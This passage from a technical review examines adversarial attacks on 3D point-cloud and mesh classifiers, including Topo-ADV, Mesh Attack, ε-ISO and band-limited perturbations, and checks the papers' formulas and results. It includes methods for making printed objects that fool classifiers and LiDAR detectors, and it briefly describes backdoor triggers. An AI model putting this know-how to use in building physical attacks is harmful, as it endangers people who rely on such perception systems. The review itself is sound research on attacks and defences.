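The two-point attack moves the fewest points, but its Hausdorff distance is 19 times that of the version that moves about 30. The Chamfer distance is nearly the same for both, and the L2 norm is slightly lowest when five points move. Tang and colleagues appear to have squared the distances, judging by the sizes of the numbers. If so, the farthest point typically ends about 0.25 from the original cloud when two points move, and about 0.06 when 30 do. An attacker who wants to avoid visible stray points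 should therefore not minimise the number of points moved.

### Changing loops and cavities

Topo-ADV, the attack by Nampoothiry and colleagues, targets the cloud's topology, meaning its connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. Separate points have no loops, so the attack uses persistent homology, which joins nearby points into edges, triangles and tetrahedra at gradually increasing distances, or scales. A loop or cavity appears at some scale b and closes at a larger scale d, and its lifetime, d − b, shows how prominent it is. Each of these scales depends on the radius of a ball through two to four particular points, so the attack can compute the gradient of the lifetime with respect to those points' positions.

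The objective is

10 · margin loss + 0.001 · topology loss + 5 · geometry loss.

One part of the topology loss first shortens the longest lifetimes and later lengthens them. Another part, ‖φ(X′) − φ(X)‖², measures how much the attack changes a numerical summary φ of all the features. Nampoothiry and colleagues want this difference to grow, but the printed objective adds it to a quantity that the attack minimises, which would keep the topology the same. The geometry loss combines a two-sided Chamfer measure with terms for normals, curvature and smooth movement. After each step, the attack removes the part of the movement along the original normal, much as SI-Adv does.

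On ModelNet40, Topo-ADV succeeded on 99.86% of clouds against PointNet and 100% against DGCNN, at about 8 seconds per cloud. The topology loss seems to contribute little, since success on PointNet was 99.19% with the margin loss alone and 99.09% with the topology loss added. The paper doesn't test the margin and geometry losses together without the topology loss, so its results don't isolate what topology adds to the full attack.

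Nampoothiry and colleagues also count the topology as changed if the entropy of the lifetimes differs at all. Almost any movement of the points would meet that criterion. The entropy shifted more for cavities than for pieces and loops, but without the same figures for other attacks, this doesn't show that Topo-ADV is unusual.

Topo-ADV's measured distortion depends heavily on the measure used. On PointNet, it scored 0.012 for how evenly the points are spread, while ten other attacks scored between 0.29 and 0.38. Those ten attacks change clouds in very different ways, so the large, uniform gap may come from how the score was calculated. When attacks were ranked by the difference between the standard deviations of curvature in the two clouds, Topo-ADV was third best of eleven on PointNet but second worst on DGCNN. Its average Hausdorff distance on ModelNet40 was 0.23, nearly a quarter of a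 unit sphere's radius, even though the attack removes movement along the normals.

### What "imperceptible" has meant

Many papers use "imperceptible" to mean that a distance is small. In *Eidos*, Zhang et al. (2024) require an adversarial cloud's distortion to be imperceptible and list the L2 norm, Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and curvature as ways to measure it. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) builds its objective for an imperceptible cloud from Hausdorff and Chamfer terms. Tang et al. and Nampoothiry et al. report distances and pictures, but no test with people. Nampoothiry et al. support their evenness score by saying that people notice irregular density, a plausible claim that they don't test.

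Wen and colleagues recruited 128 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them a picture of an original cloud beside two adversarial versions, one from GeoA³ and one from Xiang and colleagues' attack. Participants judged the GeoA³ version closer to the original in 82% of 1,500 trials. This is good evidence that GeoA³ changes a cloud's appearance less than an attack that penalises only the L2 norm. It doesn't establish that GeoA³'s changes are imperceptible, because participants could have easily noticed both changes and still judged one version closer.

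The same comparison casts doubt on the curvature-spread measure. In Nampoothiry and colleagues' results on PointNet, this measure gives Xiang and colleagues' attack a lower distortion than GeoA³, 0.95 compared with 1.71, but the participants preferred GeoA³. The two experiments used different runs of the attacks, but a measure that may reverse people's preference is weak evidence about what they can see. It can also miss changes, since roughening one part of a shape and smoothing another can leave the overall spread of curvature the same.

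Research on backdoors comes closer to testing detection. In a backdoor attack, someone alters training data so that the network later misclassifies any shape carrying a hidden trigger. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) describes a study in which 20 people saw a random mixture of clean and altered clouds and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that some had been modified. The clean clouds show how often people suspect an unaltered shape.

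*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) followed that protocol with 20 participants who had studied computer science. Each of the ten groups of point clouds contained a clean reference and five altered versions. The ratings can be used to rank the five attacks, but they can't show whether participants noticed the alterations or were just suspicious of every version, because the versions to be rated included no unaltered cloud.

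A passer-by has no original to compare a physical object with, so resemblance to an original may be the wrong test. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a study in which 105 people looked at pictures of a normal traffic cone, an adversarial one and two harmless but broken ones, and judged whether each was a valid traffic cone. They generally found the adversarial cone at least as innocent as the normal one. The attack had changed the cone's shape to look like ordinary damage, so people could accept it even if they noticed the change.

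### Simple norms or geometric terms

The strongest practical argument for the L2 norm is that its definition rarely varies, whereas papers define Chamfer distance in several ways. Xiang et al. and Tsai et al. average squared distances in one direction, Wen et al. add the same average in the other direction, and Nampoothiry et al. add both directions without squaring the distances.

Mixing definitions can produce meaningless comparisons. Nampoothiry and colleagues compare Topo-ADV with an earlier attack, CFG. They list an L2 distance of 0.22 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.36 for CFG. These can't both be plain distances in the same units, because no point can end up farther from the original cloud than the L2 norm of the whole change. The reported drop in Chamfer distance from 0.32 to 0.0024 is therefore not reliable evidence that Topo-ADV makes smaller changes.

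Norms also make it easier to prove that a classifier is safe within a given budget. In the toy classifier, the smallest change that reaches the class boundary has a squared L2 norm of 0.08, so no change with a norm below √0.08, or about 0.28, can alter the prediction. No budget gives such a guarantee under the one-sided Chamfer measure, because moving (1, 0) onto (0.5, 0.3) changed the prediction even though the measure was zero.

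Bounding some geometric measures can still guarantee that a prediction won't change. For example, if the two-sided, unsquared Hausdorff distance is below 0.2, the largest x and the largest y each change by less than 0.2, so the toy classifier must still predict A. Proving this for a curvature penalty would be harder, since its value depends on estimated normals and on which points count as neighbours.

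The L2 norm treats a bump, a slide along the surface and a slight thickening alike, but people probably don't, which is the argument for geometric terms. The Mechanical Turk result supports this, but it tested all three GeoA³ terms together with a different misclassification loss, so it doesn't show which of them people responded to. It also compared two attacks rather than different sizes of change, so it doesn't give a value of ε below which people would stop noticing.

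## Reaching a point-cloud classifier through a mesh

To fool a scanner, an attacker has to rebuild a surface from the adversarial cloud and print it as a solid object. The classifier then receives a new cloud scanned from the print, not the points that the attacker optimised, and much of the adversarial effect is lost. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* reports that success for two earlier attacks, by Tsai and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, fell from 100% to under 10% in most cases. But only three of the six rates it lists are below 10%, and the full range is 4.2% to 19.7%. These rates come from a simulation that rebuilds the surface and samples new points from it without printing it. Printing and scanning lowered success further.

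### Why rebuilding the surface weakens an attack

Wen and colleagues point out that moving the points in a cloud can either deform the surface they represent or sample the same surface at different places. Resampling the surface removes the second effect.

They therefore extended GeoA³ to favour deformation. After each gradient step, the extended attack finds the nearest original point p and its normal n, computes the accumulated displacement Δ from p, and keeps only the part along the normal:

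p′ = p + ⟨Δ, n⟩ n.

SI-Adv does the opposite, keeping only movement within the tangent plane. On a flat surface this only redistributes the points, so sampling new points would probably undo most of SI-Adv's effect there. The extended GeoA³ also penalises uneven density, which discourages solutions that rely on a strange distribution of points.

An attack that deforms the surface can still fail if the deformation is too fine. On the bumpy table top, where neighbouring points moved alternately up and down by 0.0156, a surface rebuilt through points 0.05 apart would slope at about 32 degrees. Such a rough surface is difficult to print, and a reconstruction method that smooths it also removes the attack.

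### Moving vertices instead of points

Mesh Attack, the method in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, avoids reconstruction by editing the original mesh. It keeps the triangle list F fixed and moves each vertex i by a displacement Δ_i. At every iteration, it samples a point cloud from the altered mesh, runs the classifier on it, and backpropagates the gradient from the points to the vertices.

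The loss gradient can be passed from the sampled points to the mesh vertices because each point is a weighted average of its triangle's corners, p = a·v1 + b·v2 + c·v3. With the weights held fixed, moving v1 moves p by a times that distance. If g is the gradient of the loss at p, then p contributes a·g, b·g and c·g to the gradients at the three corners. The total gradient at a vertex is the sum of the contributions from all sampled points in the triangles around it. This calculation ignores that moving vertices also changes the triangles' areas, and therefore the chance of drawing a point from each triangle.

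Suppose the point (1, 0) of the toy cloud came from a triangle with corners (1.2, 0), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.3). The attacker wants class B and uses the margin loss, whose gradient at this point is (1, 0). The table shows one descent step of 0.4 times the gradient.

| Corner | Weight | Gradient | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (1.0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.25 | (0.25, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) |
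| (0.8, −0.3) | 0.25 | (0.25, 0) | (0.7, −0.3) |

The sampled point moves by 0.15, to (0.85, 0). The same step applied directly to the point would have moved it by 0.4, but averaging over the corners reduces the movement.

The new triangle also contains points farther to the right. If the next sample has weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it lies at (0.94, 0). If the largest y in the cloud has also risen to 0.9, the classifier predicts B for the first sample and A for the second. Mesh Attack draws new points at every iteration, which helps because an attack optimised for only one set of weights could easily fail on the next scan.

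Sampling new points from the mesh at each iteration also spreads the gradient across more vertices. Max pooling still gives many points no gradient, so a vertex whose adjacent triangles contain only such points receives no gradient from the classifier in that iteration. A later sample may place a critical point, one that max pooling selects, in one of those triangles.

### The terms of the objective

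Mesh Attack minimises a C&W objective:

cross-entropy + c · (1.0 · Chamfer + 0.5 · Laplacian + 0.2 · edge term).

The weight c multiplies the penalty on the change, as in Xiang and colleagues' attack. The search for c takes ten steps between 0 and 80, with 1,500 iterations each, so one mesh can require 15,000 gradient computations.

The Chamfer term is two-sided and compares clouds sampled from the original and altered meshes. On its own it allows triangles to pass through each other and single vertices to fly away from the surface. The Laplacian term discourages this by pulling each vertex towards the average position of its neighbours:

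Laplacian = Σ_i ‖v_i − average of the neighbours of v_i‖².

This sum is not zero for the original mesh. If the tip of a cone lies 0.1 above the average of its neighbours, it contributes 0.01 before the attack begins, and minimising the term tends to flatten it. *MeshAdv* (2018), an earlier attack on networks that classify rendered images of meshes, applies a Laplacian loss to the displacements instead. The unaltered cone then has zero penalty, and a vertex is penalised only for moving differently from its neighbours.

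The third term is called an edge length loss, but the printed formula contains no lengths:

edge term = Σ (cos θ_i + 1)²,

where θ_i is the angle between the two faces that share edge i. On a flat surface this angle is 180 degrees, its cosine is −1, and the term is zero. A right-angled edge contributes 1, and two faces folded flat against each other contribute 4. The formula therefore rewards flatness. It doesn't stop an edge from growing longer, since a vertex can slide across a flat patch without changing any of the angles.

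The printed cross-entropy also needs correcting. It is −Σ y_c log p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and the paper defines y_c as the ground-truth label. Minimising this loss would make the classifier more confident in the correct class. In the toy example, the loss for the true class A is 0.51, and reducing it raises A's probability above 0.60. A targeted attack has to use the target label for y. The loss for target B starts at 0.91, and reducing it makes B more likely. An untargeted attack can keep the true label but has to reverse the sign. Since the main experiments use random targets and mostly succeed, the code presumably uses the target label.

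Finally, Mesh Attack caps each vertex's displacement, Δ_i, at 0.1. The paper calls this an infinity-norm limit, but the formula shortens Δ_i whenever its Euclidean length exceeds the cap. This limit is the same as the per-point budget used in gradient attacks on point clouds.

### How well Mesh Attack works

The experiments used Manifold40 and four point-cloud networks: PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv. In the main tests, each mesh had 2,000 faces, and the classifier received 1,024 points sampled from it. The table gives success rates for targeted attacks in simulation, including Miao and colleagues' retest of Mesh Attack and their own ε-isometric attack (ε-ISO).

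| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, after rebuilding | 14.8% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| GeoA³, after rebuilding | 19.7% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Mesh Attack, original paper | 90.2% | 98.0% | 59.4% |
| Mesh Attack, tested by Miao and colleagues | 88.1% | 94.8% | 66.8% |
| ε-ISO | 98.5% | 99.6% | 84.2% |

*3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* takes the first two rows from the GeoA³ paper, and Miao and colleagues list identical rates, so these rows are a single set of measurements. The two tests of Mesh Attack agree fairly well.

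An attack that must still fool the network after points are resampled from the mesh needs a much larger change than an attack on a fixed cloud. In an ablation on PointNet with meshes of 8,000 faces, Mesh Attack succeeded on 5.5% of objects with a cap of 0.02, 23.8% at 0.04, 54.4% at 0.06, 74.1% at 0.08 and 85.4% at 0.1. Xiang and colleagues' attack on clouds always succeeded, although most points moved less than 0.005. A higher cap would probably raise Mesh Attack's success rate further, but according to the paper, most altered meshes then contain flying vertices.

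The attack's success rate was 85.4% on closed manifold meshes but 57.2% on meshes with gaps or other defects. It peaked at 96.3% on meshes with 2,000 faces and fell to 46.7% on those with 32,000. One likely reason is that moving a patch of fixed size on a finer mesh means moving many more vertices together.

Removing the Chamfer term raised success from 85.4% to 96.6%, as expected when a constraint is removed. Removing the edge term made almost no difference, but removing the Laplacian term lowered success to 74.7%. The Laplacian penalty may help because it makes neighbouring vertices move together, and a broad deformation should survive sampling better than isolated spikes.

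### Transfer to MeshNet

The altered meshes can also go straight into a network that classifies meshes. MeshNet's accuracy on the clean ModelNet40 test set was 91.92%. On the meshes from Mesh Attack, it depended slightly on which point-cloud network the attacker had used:

| Network used for the attack | MeshNet's accuracy |
|---|---|
| PointNet | 27.43% |
| PointNet++ | 27.19% |
| DGCNN | 25.49% |
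| PointConv | 30.92% |

*3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* describes this as the first attack on a mesh classifier, although the attack never uses MeshNet's gradients. The meshes came from targeted attacks according to the text, but from untargeted ones according to the table's caption. Either way, any misclassification lowers the accuracy, so it counts as a success for the attacker.

The comparison lacks a control, because the clean accuracy was measured on ModelNet40 but the attack used meshes from Manifold40, which is harder to classify. The change of dataset is unlikely to explain the entire drop of more than 60 percentage points, but MeshNet's accuracy on unaltered Manifold40 meshes would show how much of the drop it does explain.

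### Preserving distances along the surface

Miao and colleagues criticise Mesh Attack for visible distortions and for surfaces that pass through themselves. Their ε-ISO attack also moves vertices with F fixed, but it tries to preserve lengths along the surface. They call a smooth one-to-one mapping between two surfaces ε-isometric if, for some constant n, the length s of every short curve changes to a new length s′ with

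(1 − nε)·s < s′ < (1 + nε)·s.

Checking the length of every curve is impossible, so the attack uses Gaussian curvature instead. At each point, a surface bends most in one direction and least in another, and the Gaussian curvature K is the product of the curvatures in these two directions. A sheet of paper has K = 0 even when rolled into a tube, because it stays straight in one direction. Gauss proved that bending a surface without stretching it does not change K. A change in K is therefore a sign that lengths have changed.

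On a mesh, the attack calculates K at a vertex as

K(v) = (2π − sum of the triangle angles at v) / (area around v).

The angles around a flat vertex add up to 2π, or 360 degrees. At a cube's corner three right angles meet, which leaves 90 degrees missing. Suppose a flat vertex has six evenly spaced neighbours 0.05 away. Raising it by 0.0156 narrows the angles enough to leave about 18 degrees missing, so the penalty detects the bump. The full penalty is

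1.0 · (average squared change in K) + 0.2 · Laplacian + 0.8 · edge term,

and the attack again searches for its overall weight. The misclassification loss uses the target label, as it should.

Miao and colleagues go further and claim that keeping K nearly the same guarantees that lengths stay nearly the same. Their proof describes each surface by the distance ρ and direction θ from a chosen point. Where K is positive, it writes the squared length of a tiny piece of curve as

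ds² = dρ² + (1/K) · sin²(√K · ρ) · dθ².

A change in K of less than ε then changes ds² by less than (ρ⁴/3) · ε · dθ², if one drops the higher powers of ρ. But this formula holds only if K is constant in the region. The proof also uses the same ρ and θ for corresponding points on both surfaces, which already assumes that the mapping preserves distances from the chosen point.

This assumption matters because stretching a flat rubber sheet to twice its length leaves K at zero. Choosing n larger than 1/ε would make the definition cover this case, but the definition would then no longer limit the distortion. Equal curvature is a useful check on bumps and dents, but it can't rule out stretching within flat parts, which are common in CAD models of furniture.

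The results support a more modest claim. On PointNet, ε-ISO had a higher success rate than Mesh Attack and a lower Chamfer distance (0.0031 compared with 0.0054). Its change in Gaussian curvature was one-twelfth as large, but the attack minimises this change directly. Miao and colleagues also tried mean curvature, the average of the two principal curvatures, and the shapes look less natural in their pictures.

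The Laplacian and edge terms keep the mesh from intersecting itself and barely lower the attack's success rate. On PointNet, removing the Laplacian term raised success from 98.45% to 98.72%, and removing the edge term raised it to 99.02%. But multiplying either term's weight by 20 cut success to below 70%.

### Preparing for the worst rotation

A scanner may record an object at an angle that the attacker didn't plan for. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), minimises the average loss over random transformations such as rotations. Miao and colleagues instead search for the transformations that weaken the attack most, and call their method maxima over transformation (MaxOT).

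The search starts with a few transformations and the loss that each produces. It fits these data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the loss for untried transformations and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search uses the model to choose a promising starting point, then adjusts the transformation, for example its rotation angles, by gradient ascent to increase the loss for the target class. It adds the result to the model and repeats the process to find several different transformations. The attack then changes the mesh to reduce the average loss over this set.

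The printed algorithm labels the adjustment "gradient ascent" but subtracts the gradient. With the loss as defined, subtracting it would lead to rotations under which the attack already works well, so the step should add the gradient instead.

| Success under rotation | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 76.2% | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| MaxOT from random starting points | 80.6% | 81.1% | 70.3% |
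| MaxOT | 82.5% | 84.1% | 72.4% |

Most of the gain comes from searching for harmful rotations, and the statistical model adds two to three percentage points. Robustness to rotation requires a larger change to the object. On PointNet, the Chamfer distance rose from 0.0031 without rotations to 0.0074 with either method.

### Printed and scanned objects

To test Mesh Attack physically, *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* randomly selected 15 meshes that had succeeded in simulation. After printing and scanning, 12 of them (80%) still fooled PointNet. Combined with the 90% success rate in simulation, this suggests an overall success rate of about 72%. With only 15 objects, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure is wide, running from about 55% to 93%.

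Miao and colleagues printed 100 meshes, 50 made with MaxOT and the corresponding 50 made with EOT. They report success rates against PointNet of 80.12% for MaxOT and 72.36% for EOT. If each object counted once, both rates would be multiples of 2%. They may have averaged over several scans or samples of each object, but they don't describe this. The gap corresponds to about four objects in 50, which could easily be chance.

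They conclude that printing barely reduced the success of ε-ISO, since MaxOT reached 82.50% in simulation. They say they chose the meshes at random, but not whether they chose only from those on which the simulated attack had worked. The conclusion holds if they chose regardless of the simulated result, but if they chose only from the successes, as in the Mesh Attack test, printing undid about a fifth of the attacks.

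Neither test establishes which attack works better on real objects. Miao and colleagues argue that self-intersecting surfaces can prevent Mesh Attack's meshes from being printed, but they didn't print any, and 15 were printed in the earlier test.

### Later evidence

The most recent test of a point-cloud classifier on printed objects appears to be in Tang and colleagues' 2025 paper on deforming a cloud with a cage. They rebuilt meshes from their adversarial clouds, printed them and scanned the results. They report that "some samples" fooled PointNet, but not how many they tried or what share succeeded. The test shows that an attack can survive reconstruction if the deformation is smooth enough, but it doesn't confirm a success rate near 80%.

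Their digital experiments are more informative about the two older attacks. Without a defence, both attacks again succeeded on nearly every object, but with defences, Tang and colleagues found far lower success rates than Miao and colleagues had. The table gives success rates on PointNet when the defence deletes random points (SRS), deletes outliers (SOR), deletes outliers and then adds points (DUP-Net), or restores the shape with a learned model of clean surfaces (IF-Defense).

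| Defence | Mesh Attack: Miao | Mesh Attack: Tang | ε-ISO: Miao | ε-ISO: Tang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 96.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| SRS | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.9% | 65.8% |
| SOR | 89.9% | 48.0% | 85.4% | 18.6% |
| DUP-Net | 78.3% | 58.5% | 78.6% | 16.5% |
| IF-Defense | 49.1% | 23.7% | 60.5% | 13.6% |

Tang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, which may stop closer to the original class and so be easier to undo, and this could account for part of the gap. But Mesh Attack also beat ε-ISO under every defence in their tests, whereas Miao and colleagues found ε-ISO stronger under IF-Defense. The original Mesh Attack paper's results on outlier removal are closer to those of Miao and colleagues. There, PointNet's accuracy under attack was 4.3% without a defence, 5.7% with SOR and 65.6% with IF-Defense.

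The later experiments do support the claim that ε-ISO makes smoother changes than Mesh Attack. On PointNet, ε-ISO's score on a Laplacian measure of roughness was about an eighth of Mesh Attack's. But when ten participants chose the most plausible of five adversarial versions of each of 100 objects, they picked ε-ISO's version 4.5% of the time and the cage attack's 64%. This comparison didn't include Mesh Attack.

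In research on vehicles, the attacker instead places an object in a scene, and a network has to detect objects from the points a laser scanner (LiDAR) records. Mesh Attack and ε-ISO sample the whole surface evenly, but a LiDAR records only what its beams hit. An attack described in the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) therefore computes where each beam meets the mesh and discards points hidden behind other surfaces. The attack doesn't require the result to resemble an ordinary object, which gives the attacker more freedom.

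The survey also cites a 3D-printing size limit of 45 × 45 × 41 cm. A classifier that rescales every cloud can't distinguish a miniature table from a full-size one, but on a road an object's size affects how many LiDAR beams hit it. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) adds that it is hard to check directly during optimisation whether a mesh could physically exist. Attackers can build this requirement into how they represent the shape, or penalise a proxy such as roughness. Mesh Attack and ε-ISO use penalties, and a low penalty makes a printable mesh more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

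## Attacking networks that read the mesh itself

Networks such as MeshCNN, MeshNet and MeshWalker take both the vertex positions V and the triangle list F of a mesh as input. An attacker could change either, but the attacks on mesh classifiers described here, which date from 2020 to 2024, change only V. In *Generating Adversarial Surfaces via Band-Limited Perturbations*, Mariani, Cosmo and colleagues (2020) explicitly rule out adding, switching or removing vertices or edges. Two newer attacks, the cage attack by Tang and colleagues (2025) and Topo-ADV by Nampoothiry and colleagues (2026), target point-cloud classifiers.

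### Why the triangle list stays fixed

Gradient descent can adjust vertex positions because they vary continuously, but two vertices either share an edge or don't, so the loss has no gradient with respect to connectivity. The attacker would have to test discrete edits by running the network on each edited mesh. A closed mesh with 500 faces has 750 edges, so testing every edge flip takes up to 750 runs, and testing every pair of flips takes about 281,000.

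Many edits also damage the mesh. Deleting a triangle leaves a hole, and MeshCNN requires a manifold surface. Even an edge flip, which replaces the edge shared by two triangles with the other diagonal of the quadrilateral they form, can fail. On a tetrahedron, every flip would join two vertices that already share an edge. Other networks accept only one fixed mesh layout. ChebyNet, a mesh classifier used in several of these experiments, needs every training shape to have the same vertices in the same order.

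Keeping F fixed rules out some edits that wouldn't change the shape. For example, a flat diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±1) can be split into two triangles along either its long or its short diagonal. The table shows how flipping the edge from one diagonal to the other changes the inputs to three networks.

| Input | Long diagonal | Short diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| MeshCNN: angle between the triangles | 180° | 180° |
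| MeshCNN: angle opposite the edge, in each triangle | 127° | 53° |
| MeshCNN: edge length divided by triangle height | 4 | 1 |
| MeshNet: face centres | (0, ±0.33) | (±0.67, 0) |
| MeshWalker: step along the diagonal | (±4, 0) | (0, ±2) |

None of the attacks below tries such flips, so their results don't show how much the restriction costs an attacker.

### From features back to vertices

With F fixed, every feature depends smoothly on the positions of a few vertices, except where a triangle collapses to a line. The chain rule therefore gives the gradient with respect to V.

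The calculation is simplest for MeshWalker, which reads a walk as a series of displacements d_t = v_t − v_(t−1). Let g_t be the gradient of the loss with respect to d_t. Moving v_t changes the step into it and the step out of it by opposite amounts, so the gradient with respect to v_t is g_t − g_(t+1), which is zero when g_t and g_(t+1) are equal.

For a face normal, let h be the height of a vertex v above the opposite edge of its triangle. Let n be the unit normal, and let u be the unit vector in the triangle's plane that points from that edge towards v at a right angle. Moving v by a small distance δ along n tilts the triangle and changes the normal by about −(δ/h)·u. If the loss has gradient g with respect to the normal, v therefore receives

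−(g · u / h) · n.

Moving v within the plane doesn't change the normal. The division by h makes small triangles sensitive. With h = 0.05, raising v by 0.005 tilts the face by about 6 degrees. The same movement changes the angle between this triangle and its neighbour by about δ/h, so the attacker can also change MeshCNN's features.

MeshNet also uses face centres, and each corner of a face receives a third of the gradient at its centre. When Belder and colleagues attacked MeshNet through its own gradients, they moved the face centres and interpolated each vertex's position from the faces around it. The resulting movement differs from the exact vertex gradient, and opposite movements of neighbouring faces can cancel out. The interpolation may partly explain why this white-box attack needed 8% more distortion than their attack through an imitating network.

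Simplifying a mesh before classification prevents gradients from reaching the original vertices. The usual procedure collapses edges one at a time, and the choice of the next edge is discrete, so it can't be differentiated. When a SHREC11 mesh is reduced from 18,000 faces to 500, the gradient reaches only the roughly 250 vertices that remain, not the 9,000 or so in the original file. MeshCNN has a similar gap inside the network, where gradients pass through the features that pooling merges but not through the choice of edges to collapse.

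Kang and colleagues faced another form of the problem with SubdivNet, which accepts only meshes with a special subdivision structure. They attacked ordinary meshes and then converted them. SubdivNet's accuracy fell from 100% to 62.50%, but the attack used a different network's gradients, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect the conversion removed.

### Band-limited perturbations

Moving each vertex along its own gradient makes a surface jagged. Mariani and colleagues point out that this jitter is hard to see in a point cloud but obvious on a rendered surface. They prevent it by building the displacement from a few smooth patterns.

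The patterns come from the mesh's Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much a quantity varies between neighbouring vertices. Let f be one number per vertex, such as its movement along the x-axis. The roughness R(f) is a weighted sum of squared differences across the edges. An edge's weight is (cot α + cot β)/2, where α and β are the angles opposite it in its two triangles. The Laplacian's eigenvectors φ_1, φ_2, … are perpendicular patterns of unit length, and the roughness of each pattern is its eigenvalue, with 0 = λ_1 < λ_2 ≤ λ_3 and so on. If f = Σ a_i φ_i, then

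‖f‖² = Σ a_i² and R(f) = Σ λ_i a_i².

A displacement that uses only the first k patterns therefore satisfies R(f) ≤ λ_k · ‖f‖². Its roughness can't exceed a fixed multiple of its squared size, whatever coefficients the attacker chooses. The restriction also costs little if the ideal displacement is already smooth, because the part it removes satisfies

Σ over i > k of a_i² ≤ R(f)/λ_(k+1).

For example, four vertices in a ring with equal weights have eigenvalues 0, 2, 2 and 4. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which moves neighbours in opposite directions, has eigenvalue 4. With k = 3, the attacker can't use this pattern. An attempt to move a single vertex, (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes (0.75, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25), so the other three vertices move as well.

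The altered mesh is X′ = X + Φv, where Φ is an n × k matrix of the first k eigenvectors and v is a k × 3 matrix of coefficients. If G is the gradient with respect to the vertices, the gradient with respect to v is ΦᵀG. With the default k = 40, the attack on a mesh of 7,000 vertices optimises 120 numbers instead of 21,000. Only the displacement has to be smooth, so the mesh keeps details such as fingers and noses. Topo-ADV uses a graph Laplacian penalty to discourage rough displacements, but still allows them.

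The targeted attack minimises a C&W objective with the margin loss. Its distance term compares the lengths between nearby vertices before and after the attack:

Σ_i Σ over j near i of (‖x_i − x_j‖ − ‖x′_i − x′_j‖)².

Here "near" means within three edges. Moving the whole object leaves this sum at zero, and the optimisation sometimes fooled the classifier just by moving the object. So Mariani and colleagues added a penalty to keep the mesh's centre in place.

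The untargeted attack adapts iterated FGSM. Each iteration adds a sign step of 0.3 times the median edge length to the displacement, projects the result onto the first k patterns, and then limits each vertex's movement to 3 times the median edge length. This final limit can reintroduce some roughness when it shortens a movement. Taking sign steps on the coefficients v worked poorly because the sign gives every pattern the same weight, although the patterns affect the shape unequally.

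The table compares the targeted attack with an ordinary C&W attack on the vertices. The L2 column gives the average movement per vertex, and the last column gives the average change in mean curvature.

| Dataset and task | Attack | Success | L2 | Curvature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST: body pose | C&W | 63.8% | 0.043 | 21.6 |
| | Band-limited | 100% | 0.062 | 3.05 |
| CoMA: identity from a face | C&W | 89% | 0.0031 | 9.95 |
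| | Band-limited | 94% | 0.0085 | 3.30 |
| SMAL: type of animal | C&W | 100% | 0.015 | 5.05 |
| | Band-limited | 100% | 0.036 | 2.51 |

The band-limited attack changed curvature less on every dataset but moved the vertices farther. A smooth pattern has to move a broad region to produce the same effect as moving a few isolated vertices.

The ordinary attack can make every band-limited change, so a perfect search without the restriction would succeed at least as often. The band-limited attack had higher success rates on FAUST and CoMA, so the ordinary attack evidently missed some of the changes available to it, perhaps because it optimised far more variables. In the untargeted attack on FAUST, though, the restriction lowered success from 100% to 88.8%.

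The bandwidth k controls the trade-off between fooling the classifier and keeping the shape natural. In one example, k = 10 was too small to fool the classifier, while k = 100 distorted the head and elongated the fingers. Mariani and colleagues show pictures but report no test with people, and they acknowledge that some smooth changes look unnatural. They designed the method for bodies, faces and animals, and say that it doesn't suit rigid objects without modification.

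### One perturbation for many shapes

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a classifier on many inputs. An attacker can add the same pixel pattern to every image, but vertex displacements made for one mesh can't be reused this way on another, because the second mesh may have different vertices in a different order.

Rampini, Pestarini and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes*, perturb the Laplacian's eigenvalues instead. The first k eigenvalues form a list of the same length for every shape, and bending a surface without stretching it leaves them unchanged. The attack multiplies the i-th eigenvalue of every shape by the same factor, 1 + ρ_i. Multiplying makes the perturbation independent of size, since doubling a shape's dimensions divides all its eigenvalues by four.

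The classifier still needs a mesh, so the attack has to find a smooth deformation of each shape that produces the desired eigenvalues. With σ(X) for the list of eigenvalues, it minimises

Σ over shapes of ‖σ(X)(1 + ρ) − σ(X + Φα)‖² + c · (untargeted margin loss).

The first term is zero when the deformations change every shape's eigenvalues by the same factors. With the usual 60 eigenvalues and 20 smooth patterns, an attack on 15 shapes optimises 60 shared numbers and 60 more per shape, or 960 in total.

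The gradient has to pass through the eigenvalues. Let W hold the Laplacian's edge weights and A the area around each vertex, so that Wφ = λAφ, with φ scaled so that φᵀAφ = 1. Differentiating both sides and multiplying by φᵀ makes the terms with dφ cancel, which leaves

dλ = φᵀ(dW − λ · dA)φ.

W and A depend on the triangles' angles and areas, which in turn depend on the vertex positions. The formula needs an eigenvalue that isn't repeated, so it would not give a well-defined derivative for the eigenvalue 2, which appears twice in the ring example.

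On SMAL, the universal attack used groups of 15 shapes from the same class and fooled ChebyNet on every shape and PointNet on 93.3%. Sharing the perturbation raised the average vertex movement on ChebyNet from 0.077 to 0.090. Rampini and colleagues also list 0.036 for Mariani and colleagues' attack on the same dataset, although that attack was targeted, a harder task. Universality alone can't explain the spectral method's larger changes, because its figure was already 0.077 without sharing.

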